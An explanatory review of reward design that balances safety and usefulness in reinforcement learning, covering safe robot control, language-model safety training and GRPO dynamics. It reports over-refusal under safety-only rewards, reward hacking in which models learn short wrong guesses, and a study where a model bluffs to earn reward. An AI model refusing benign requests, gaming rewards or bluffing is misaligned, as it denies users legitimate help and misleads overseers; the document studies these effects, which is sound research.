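Many tasks have no target to reach. A robot that earns reward for every metre it runs needs a value that adds up task reward while still respecting the worst safety margin. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build one from two parts. If the robot takes action a in state s, then

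Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × min{reward, margin} + γ × min{reward + expected V(next state), safety value}

The safety value comes from the safety Bellman equation for the robot's current policy. The second minimum takes the smaller of the value of continuing the task and the value that safety allows. In the following examples, γ is 0.9, the immediate reward is 1, the current margin is 9 and the next state is worth 6.

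| Action | Continuing value | Safety value | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run where there is plenty of room | 7 | 8 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4 |
| Run through a narrow gap | 7 | 2 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Run towards a person | 7 | −4 | 0.1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 |

With plenty of room, Q is 1 + 0.9 × 6, the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other two cases, the safety value limits Q, so more task reward later would not raise it.

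Rao and colleagues also derive what a policy maximises over a whole episode:

the minimum, over stopping times τ, of E[task reward before τ + γ^τ × ((1 − γ) × min{reward, margin} + γ × safety value)]

where the reward, margin and safety value in the last part are those at time τ, and earlier rewards are discounted as usual. They compare the stopping time to a safety inspector. It is as if the inspector could halt the run at whatever moment made the expected total lowest, and pay the robot its safety value in place of all later task reward. The robot does best with a policy that gives the inspector no reason to halt it.

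The scale problem of the minimum rule returns here in a severe form. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a γ of 0.99, the task can be worth 100, while a margin in metres might be 2. The safety value would nearly always be lower, and the robot would spend its time getting away from people. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a constant K. Their sufficient size is

K = (2 − γ) × R_max / ((1 − γ) × δ)

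where R_max is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, among safe policies. With an R_max of 1 and a δ of 0.1, K is 1,010. At that size the safety value never limits a safe policy, so safe policies compete only on task reward while dangerous actions get strongly negative values. The minimum has become something close to a switch. If some safe policies come arbitrarily close to the limit, δ is 0 and no finite K is enough to guarantee the best task return.

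Learning is delicate because the robot's policy comes from Q, the safety value depends on the policy, and Q depends on the safety value. Rao and colleagues update the safety value quickly and Q slowly, so that the safety value has time to adjust as the policy changes. For finitely many states and actions, they prove that learning converges to the best task return available to any safe policy, even against an adversary that disturbs the robot. But the theorem assumes that learning stays close to a set of values that produce safe policies, so it doesn't show that training from an unsafe start will reach such values.

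They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. They trained each method five times and ran each trained agent 300 times. The table gives the average return and safety cost for four of the tasks. The safety filter overrides a task policy when the robot gets close to danger. SAC, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
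|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
| Ant Velocity (v0) | 941; 0.00 | 674; 0.05 | 113; 0.89 | 1,252; 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity (v0) | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 | 2,256; 0.15 |

JointSAC's highest safety cost on any task was 0.03, on Hopper. A Lagrangian method earned more reward than JointSAC on four of the 11 tasks, but with a higher safety cost. (The 152.87 probably reflects one failed training run out of five, since the standard deviation was 341.) The filter was usually about as safe as JointSAC but earned much less reward on most tasks. Rao and colleagues point out that a filter can make a robot jerk back and forth at the edge of danger, because the task policy keeps pushing it towards the danger.

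JointSAC's costs are close to zero but not exactly zero, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. They also say that a very large K can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune K by hand.

### Worst margin against summed cost

Most of these comparisons change the whole algorithm, which makes it hard to tell how much the worst-margin rule contributes. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) comes closer to isolating its effect. The agents follow instructions such as "reach this place, then that one, and never enter this region". Each agent learns one value for the task and another for the lowest safety margin it expects to meet. It then picks the action with the highest task value among those whose safety value is above zero. During training, the discount factor for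 the safety value rises towards 1.

In one experiment they replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of safety costs and required the agent to keep that sum below a limit. They tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and reported the best. Results for the tasks with safety constraints, with standard deviations, were:

| Safety constraint | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin | 545.8 ± 365.5 | 75.4% ± 39.1 |
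| Summed cost | 8.0 ± 24.9 | 4.6% ± 11.0 |

The reward is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its final goal. With the summed cost, the agents hardly ever completed the task. Manganaris and colleagues explain that to predict a total, the agent must estimate everything that will go wrong over a long future, while to predict the lowest margin, it only has to recognise whether anything will. The lowest margin also has a natural limit of zero, whereas a suitable limit on a sum depends on the size of the costs.

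The gap is very large, but the experiment changed both the rule and the safety signal. The agents with the lowest-margin rule received a graded margin that showed how close they were to a violation, while the others received a cost only when a violation happened. That extra information may explain some of the gap.

### Margins, rare failures and noise

All these methods need a margin function, and outside navigation there may be no obvious distance to measure. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) wanted to predict when a robot arm was about to fail to grasp an object. Their margin was itself a weighted sum of three scores, which measured whether the camera could see the object, whether the object looked familiar and whether the gripper was well placed. Fixed weights would not work, because the gripper has to block the camera's view as it closes on the object, so they trained a network to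 choose the weights at each moment.

They also needed examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real robot, so they reconstructed the scene in a simulator and disturbed the arm there. They recorded about 500 attempts per task, and roughly 40% of them failed.

Without such examples, a worst case is hard to learn. Suppose a route has a margin of 2 on 999 crossings in 1,000 and −1 on the other. A robot that tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the collision. If it never does, it would overestimate the average margin by only 0.003 but the worst margin by 3. An estimate that is mistakenly low can also spread, because the recursion passes it back to every earlier state that leads to it. Manganaris and colleagues may be right that the lowest margin is easier to predict than a total, but only once the training data contain enough violations.

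When outcomes are random, an action can also have a positive average value and still risk a collision. If an action leads to a state worth 5 nine times in ten and to an unavoidable collision worth −1 otherwise, its average value is 4.4. This action would count as comfortably safe under Rao and colleagues' equation, which averages over next states. Their proof assumes that every action with any chance of leading to an irrecoverable state has a clearly negative safety value, which isn't true here.

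A designer could instead use the worst possible next state, but if every action has some tiny chance of disaster, they all look unsafe. Pan and colleagues' probability threshold avoids both problems, but the designer must state how much risk is acceptable.

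## Capped and multiplied rewards in language-model training

A language model that answers questions usually receives one reward for each complete response, so the designer doesn't have to track the worst moment over thousands of steps. But like the robot that stays parked, the model can be safe without being useful, because the reply "I can't help with that" contains nothing dangerous, whatever the question. If only safety counts, refusing everything scores very well, and the result is over-refusal, in which the model declines requests it could safely answer.

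### What a safety-only reward teaches

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason before it answers (thinking mode) or answer straight away (non-thinking mode). The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped any prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because it offered no contrast between safe and unsafe responses to learn from. That left about 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

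One version of the model was trained on the safety-only reward, which gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other. Its refusal rate in non-thinking mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

Many of those refusals were reasonable, since the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the benign ones (64%). Training did not discourage refusing benign prompts, because every training prompt was harmful and a refusal always earned the maximum score.

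### The cap, case by case

The other version of the model trained on the capped reward, which the Qwen team calls a hybrid. Its helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2. The cap is −10 if the guard model finds the reasoning or the answer unsafe and −5 if the response is a refusal, and any other response keeps its full helpfulness score. (Letting the guard model judge the reasoning as well as the answer carries risks of its own.)

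In one WildJailbreak prompt, a user asks, supposedly for a thriller, how someone could arrange a relative's fall down the stairs and make it look like an accident. The table lists scores for four possible responses, and the helpfulness scores are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Guard model's finding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on plot and motive, with no usable method | 4 | Safe | 4 |
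| A workable method | 7 | Unsafe | −10 |
| "I can't help with that" | −1 | Refusal | −5 |
| A safe but incoherent answer | −12 | Safe | −12 |

The cap ranks the useful safe answer first, the refusal second and the workable method last. Subtracting 10 for an unsafe response and 5 for a refusal would instead rank the dangerous method above the refusal, with scores of 7 − 10 = −3 and −1 − 5 = −6. Under subtraction, a dangerous answer can always get a higher reward by being more helpful, whereas the cap keeps its reward at or below −10.

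The cap limits the reward for an unsafe response but does not guarantee a minimum for a safe one. The incoherent answer is safe, but at −12 it ranks below the workable method at −10. If helpfulness scores never fall below −5, no safe answer can rank below a refusal, and every refusal ranks above every unsafe response. If they sometimes fall to −12, a safe answer can rank below an unsafe one. The values −10 and −5 therefore suit one helpfulness model, and a designer who switches to another has to check its range again.

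Giving every unsafe response exactly −10 would be worse than giving it min(−10, helpfulness), because an incoherent answer that scores −12 could then gain two points just by becoming unsafe. Under the minimum rule, an answer that becomes unsafe gains only if it also becomes more helpful. For example, a dangerous detail that raises its helpfulness from −12 to −8 would raise its reward from −12 to −10.

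One remedy is to compress the helpfulness scores into a range entirely above the caps. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a different method, from OpenAI, which fits the combined reward to rank responses correctly instead of relying on fixed numbers.

The cap also means that a mistake by the guard model can sharply lower a helpful answer's reward. When the Qwen team tested the 4-billion-parameter guard model on a benchmark called WildGuardTest, it detected 98.4% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it flagged as refusals were not refusals. In training, such a mistake would give an answer with a helpfulness score of 4 a reward of −5. The formula also doesn't specify how to treat responses given the guard model's middle label, "controversial". The safety-only reward treats them as failures, but if the hybrid reward caps only responses labelled unsafe,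 controversial ones keep their full helpfulness score.

### What the hybrid reward achieved

The Qwen team judged the results with Qwen3-235B and WildGuard instead of the guard model, since the trained model might have learned to exploit the guard model's errors. The table gives the share of responses that each judge classified as safe, and the refusal rate as measured by WildGuard.

| Mode | Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals |
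|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Non-thinking | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The hybrid reward made the model much safer without the mass refusals, but how safe depends on the judge. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard classified 1.9% of responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The judges agreed almost perfectly about the safety-only model, probably because refusals are much easier to classify than answers that engage with a harmful request while trying to stay harmless. Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge even though it is not fully independent of the guard model, whose training data another version of Qwen3-235B helped to label.

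The 5.3% refusal rate is a little odd because about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, and many designers would want a plain refusal to some of them. The −5 cap discourages refusal even for those prompts, so the model learns to give a harmless answer instead. In the thriller example, the trained model discussed the characters' motives and the consequences of the crime.

In thinking mode, the hybrid model's score fell from 65.6 to 63.5 on AIME25 (competition maths), from 48.4 to 47.5 on LiveCodeBench (programming) and from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA (knowledge). But its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general response quality, rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

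The experiment shows that adding helpfulness and a refusal penalty fixes the worst fault of a safety-only reward. The Qwen team did not test a weighted sum of the same scores, so it is unclear whether a cap was needed. A sum with well-chosen penalties might have done as well.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied the rewards instead when it trained GPT-5. It had taught earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, one worded more suspiciously than the other. OpenAI's o3, one of these earlier models, answered the neutral version in full and refused the other outright.

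The newer method, safe-completion training, scores the response instead of the request. The reward is the response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1.

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or, indirectly, by explaining why it won't give certain details and offering a useful alternative. On the pyrotechnics question, for example, GPT-5 declined to give figures but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores poorly on helpfulness, so its reward is low.

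The table compares the product with the minimum rule on four possible responses to the same question. The scores are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with a borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

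The minimum and the product are equal whenever either score is 0 or 1. When both scores are strictly between 0 and 1, the product is lower because each shortfall reduces it. In this example, the response with the borderline detail scores higher under the minimum rule, but the response with only general guidance scores higher under the product.

The product also rises when either score improves. Making the response with the borderline detail 0.1 more helpful raises its product by 0.07, and making it 0.1 safer raises it by 0.08. Under the minimum rule, only the gain in safety would raise the reward. The product loses this advantage when one score is 0, since improving the other then adds nothing.

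Yuan and colleagues say they aim to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping strictly to the safety policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores is more lenient than that aim. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety earns a reward of 0.6, so a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness earns more if its safety score is above 0.67. How strictly the reward enforces the policy therefore depends heavily on how readily the safety model gives violations intermediate scores.

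A product of scores has no explicit weight like the adjustable one in Safe RLHF, but a designer can add one by raising a score to a power. If the reward were helpfulness × safety², the more helpful response would need a safety score above 0.82 to receive the higher reward.

Multiplying task and safety scores is less sensitive to scale than taking their minimum, because halving every safety score halves every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding a constant to every safety score can change the ranking. For example, if one response scores 0.6 for the task and 1.0 for safety, and another scores 0.9 and 0.6, their products are 0.60 and 0.54. Adding 0.5 to both safety scores makes the products 0.90 and 0.99, so the less safe response ranks higher.

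Negative scores cause a worse problem, which *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains for a robot that moves around and handles objects. When the robot violates a constraint, its penalties shrink along with its task rewards. If the robot normally loses 2 points for jerky movement and a violation multiplies everything by 0.1, it loses only 0.2 points for jerky movement during a violation. The penalty is therefore smallest when the robot is breaking the rules. The remedy is to rewrite each penalty as a positive reward with an upper limit.

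The same thing would happen if a designer multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score that could be negative. An answer with a helpfulness score of −4 would get a reward of −4 if its safety score were 1, but only −0.4 if its safety score were 0.1. The model could therefore increase an unhelpful answer's reward by making the answer less safe.

### How safe-completion training compared with refusal training

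OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. For the human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from ChatGPT traffic. Three to five people compared each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's policy.

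The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They rated the safe-completion model's responses "unsafe", the lowest of four levels, a third less often than the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest.

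An automatic evaluation on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 3 to a response that offers good alternatives, so a model trained to replace bare refusals with alternatives will score well almost by definition. The grader also scored helpfulness only for responses it had judged safe.

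On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. The released models, o3 and GPT-5, differed more. Among responses judged unsafe on these prompts, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model with different training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

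Even in the controlled comparison, the two models differed in more than their reward rule. Before reinforcement learning, they learned from different example responses. The refusal-trained model's examples either complied or refused, while the other model's included full answers, partial answers that left out risky details, and refusals that suggested alternatives. Some of the improvement could have come from these examples, and some from having a graded safety score at all. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that used the minimum or a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the results can't show how much the multiplication contributed.

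### Separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts

Caps and products apply the same formula to every prompt. A designer can also sort the prompts beforehand and reward different behaviour in each group. *Llama 2* described an early version of this in 2023. Meta tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was then

- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15
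- the helpfulness score otherwise

The formula uses only one score for each response. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. As with the cap, a safe but useless answer can rank below an unsafe one, since a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns less than an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14. On a tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, so a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 earns 0.95.

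On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags were therefore important, because an unsafe response to an untagged prompt could easily have scored above 0.15 and received its full helpfulness score. After choosing between the scores, Meta converted the result to log-odds and rescaled it, which made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty for drifting from the original model.

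Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, label every training prompt harmful or benign and reverse the reward for refusing. The model must first reason about whether the request is safe and then answer, and it earns a format reward for keeping to this structure. It gains a further reward for refusing a harmful prompt and loses the same amount for refusing a benign one. If both rewards are 1, the possibilities are:

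| Prompt | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 |
| Benign | 0 | 1 or more |

An answer to a benign prompt earns a reward above 1 if it is more helpful than the average response to that prompt. Below-average answers incur no penalty because Zhang and colleagues did not want a mediocre answer's low score to interfere with the safety reward. The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

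The experiments used three small models and fewer than 200 training steps. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on WildGuardTest, the accuracy on CoCoNot's benign questions (which falls when a model refuses them), and the change in score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Successful attacks | Accuracy on benign questions | Change in maths score |
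|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

Attacks became much less successful on all three models. The other results were mixed. The largest model refused more benign questions than before, and the Llama model became noticeably worse at maths. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method removes the trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore too strong.

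AlphaAlign detects refusals by looking for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". This takes little compute and needs no guard model, but it gives a careful answer that offers a safe alternative to a harmful prompt the same reward, 1, as complete instructions for causing harm. The model is therefore trained to refuse harmful prompts outright, the behaviour that safe-completion training tries to replace. The safety tests also used the same phrase-matching to screen responses before a separate guard model judged them.

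Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, use a guard model to make this distinction. Any safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5, whether or not it is a refusal. The other prompts, called "sensitive", are benign but look risky, such as a question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. A response to one of these earns 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for complying, so a refusal gets 0.5 and a safe, compliant answer gets 1.5. The model being trained can look up written safety rules before it answers, and a gate reduces its total reward to 0 if it invents a rule without looking it up.

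After learning to imitate examples, but before reinforcement learning, the version of the model based on Qwen3-4B refused 16.3% of benign requests on average across five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning cut this to 6.0%, while the average safety score rose from 96.0% to 98.9%.

About four-fifths of the total fall in refusals came from OR-Bench-Hard, where the refusal rate fell from 47.2% to 6.0%. The sensitive prompts used in training came from the same collection, OR-Bench. On the other four benchmarks, refusals fell by 0.3 to 6 percentage points. A version of Qwen3Guard was both the source of the reward and the judge in the tests, an overlap the Qwen team had avoided in its own experiment.

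When Wang and colleagues trained the model with the reward alone, leaving out the imitation stage and the rule lookups, safety was more than 10 points lower. To discourage unnecessary lookups, they also tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward for looking up rules on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether, although the penalty was only a fifteenth of the maximum reward.

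A model can also give a safe response for the wrong reason, for instance by refusing anything that contains an alarming word. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) addresses this with a gate. The model first commits to a plan, and a safe answer earns the main reward only if the plan is correct:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

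A model that refuses without recognising the threat now loses half a point. But when the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer scores higher than a safe one under this part of the reward. The full reward adds weighted terms for safety and four other qualities, so the safety term has to be worth more than half a point for the safe answer to score higher overall, unless the other terms make up the difference.

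## What training does with a combined reward

The last section ranked the possible responses to find the one each rule rewards most, but a model may not learn to give that response. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. If the model never writes the response with the highest reward, training can't reinforce it. The policy that training reaches can therefore differ from the best policy under the reward, and how much they differ depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

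### How GRPO scores a group of responses

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, eight in the examples here, and GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

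Suppose a model is learning to solve maths problems, with a main reward for correctness and a side reward for brevity. In one group of eight answers, all are wrong and two are short.

| Weight on brevity | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a short answer | Advantage of a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.217 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

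The weight cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. If K of n responses share the higher of two rewards, each gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), which here is √3.

The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one of the six long answers is right. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the right answer gets an advantage of 2.62 and the two short wrong answers get −0.13 each. With equal weights, all three get 1.29. A small weight on brevity therefore keeps training from reinforcing short wrong answers on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on problems it always gets wrong.

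If all eight responses have the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. But if one response scores 0.001 more than the other seven, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which uses GRPO to make language models unlearn chosen material, rounds a classifier's scores to two decimal places.

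Several variants change the normalisation. Dr.GRPO subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the short answers in the table would get 0.075 with the lower weight and 0.375 with the higher one. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. If the rewards are added first, a response that beats its group on two rewards can get the same advantage as a response that beats it on only one.

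Separate normalisation also matters for the constrained formulation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that if rewards and costs are summed before normalisation, changing the weight on one constraint alters the effective weight of the others. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies, normalises the task reward and the safety cost separately before applying the Lagrange multiplier. In the maths example, a weight of 0.1 applied after normalisation would give each short answer 0.17 instead of 1.73.

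### Why the easier score tends to win

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. For the maths example, its three actions are:

- guess: always earns the brevity reward, and also earns the correctness reward with probability η (eta)
- solve: earns both rewards with probability η; failing that, earns correctness alone with probability ρ (rho), and otherwise nothing
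- neither: earns nothing

If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, guessing is right 10% of the time and solving is right 91% of the time. Guessing still earns a higher average total from the two rewards, 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 compared with 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 for solving, even though most people would call solving much better.

Their theorem covers every combining rule whose combined reward stays the same when the two rewards are swapped, never falls when either reward rises, and is higher for one success than for none. For any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the model did at the start.

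The proof compares the two actions when they don't earn both rewards. Guessing then always earns one reward, while solving earns one only with probability ρ. Because the rule treats the rewards alike, it gives no extra credit for the one that was harder to earn. The gap between the two average rewards is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 in the example. Guessing also has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

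Guessing can take a long time to replace solving. In one calculation, Li and colleagues started with a 45% chance of solving and a 5% chance of guessing. Solving became more common at first, but guessing then replaced it, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. A designer who stopped the run early would have seen only the increase in solving.

In this simplified model, guessing is the best policy under the summed reward, so the problem is the reward, not the search for a good policy. The model also keeps ρ fixed, whereas a real language model can get better at solving problems as it trains.

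Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how much that improvement can matter. They trained a language model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it followed always earned a reward of b, even without a proof. Claiming that it didn't follow earned r, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. When the statement didn't follow, the model could bluff by claiming that it did and still earn b. The honest claim succeeded with probability p, which was about 0.77 at the start on the easier puzzles.

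The honest claim has the higher expected reward when p × r / b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov started this ratio just below that, at 0.95, and ran the training four times. Honesty fell in every run and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85%. In four other runs, they replaced the program's verdict with a random draw that gave r with the same 77% probability, however good the list was. The model ended up bluffing in all four. Both setups had the same expected reward at the start, but only the program's verdict rewarded the model for writing better lists, and its success rate rose in time to give honesty the higher expected reward.

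### Which rules the theorem covers

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum rule, because that rule gives the same reward for one success as for none. But in the simplified model, the minimum rule still doesn't favour solving over guessing, because each earns both rewards with probability η and so has the same average reward. When scores are 0 or 1, the product rule gives the same rewards as the minimum rule.

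A soft minimum meets the theorem's conditions, however closely it approximates the strict minimum. With k at 100 and scores of 0 or 1, it gives a short wrong answer only about 0.007 more than a long wrong one. In a group without correct answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges that difference to the full 1.73.

The log-sigmoid sum loses its "and" effect completely when scores are 0 or 1. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, no success gives about −4.25, one gives −2.25 and two give −0.25. The steps are equal, so after normalisation the advantages are identical to those from a plain sum. (With graded scores, as in the original experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule does favour balanced responses.)

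### Testing the minimum rule on language models

Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). One setting gave a side reward for responses shorter than 200 tokens. The other gave a deliberately silly side reward for negative final answers, which were correct on only about 5% of problems.

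The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 side reward | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
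| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the minimum rule did no better than the equal sum. Under both, the models stopped reasoning and wrote only an answer, about nine tokens long. Separate normalisation didn't help, since a short answer still gets the full 1.73 from the brevity reward when no answer in its group is correct.

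Lowering the weight on the side reward worked in only one of the four cases. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers on the 1.7B model, and at every weight it ended up giving negative answers nearly 100% of the time. In their simplified model, when no response could earn both rewards and solving succeeded one time in five, guessing won even with a side reward worth a thousandth of the main one. Without the division by the standard deviation, solving would win in that case if the ratio of the side weight to the main weight was below ρ. They tested Dr.GRPO on the language models only with equal weights, so the more promising combination of Dr.GRPO and a small side weight remains untested.

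### How the minimum rule led to guessing

The rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, yet training with it produced a model that writes mostly short wrong answers. Li and colleagues don't trace the process step by step, but their figures suggest how it happened.

Before training, only 2.4% of the 1.7B model's responses were short enough for the brevity reward, and 0.6% were both short and correct. At that rate, at most about one group in 20 contains a response that scores above 0 under the minimum rule. The model learns nothing from the other groups, because all eight responses score 0.

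When a group of eight contains one short correct response, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, even if some of them are correct but too long. At the start, more than nine in ten of the model's correct responses were too long, so the rule discouraged most of its successful reasoning. About a quarter of its short responses were correct, so writing less raised the chance of a reward from zero to about one in four. Writing less was also much easier to learn than better maths.

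The model then overshot, and its nine-token guesses were right 12.5% of the time (20.5% for the 4B model). Models trained with the gate gave short correct answers 16.4% and 33.2% of the time, respectively, so they would have earned more reward under the minimum rule than the models trained on it. Training with the minimum rule therefore failed to find a higher-reward policy that the models were capable of learning.

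The pass@4 figures help explain why the models changed so little. If four guesses were independent and each had a 12.5% chance of being right, at least one would be right 41% of the time. The actual figure was 14.2%, barely above the rate for a single guess. The 1.7B model evidently gave much the same answer each time, so most groups of answers were entirely right or entirely wrong and gave the model no contrast to learn from.

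The Lagrange multiplier runs show how hard it is to recover. The multiplier, which was the weight on brevity, fell whenever more than half the responses were short. Once the models passed that level, the weight dropped to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. The 1.7B model still finished at 0.140, whereas the untrained model had reached 0.481 with the same correctness reward.

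With the negative-answer reward, only the few problems whose correct answer was negative could earn anything under the minimum rule, so a habit of giving negative answers did not reduce a model's reward during training. The 1.7B model learned some maths from those problems and reached 0.387. The 4B model gave negative answers 76% of the time and fell to 0.051.

The starting models were unusually weak for such a test. They got about 7% and 5% of single attempts right, and their average response was close to the 512-token limit, so many responses probably ended before reaching an answer. Li and colleagues also combined correctness with brevity under the minimum rule for two Llama models, which began with about 50% and 55% accuracy on an easier set of problems. Neither model collapsed. Both learned to reason within the 128 tokens allowed and got between 55% and 62% right, compared with 77% for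 correctness alone. Both Llama models collapsed with the negative-answer reward.

### Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

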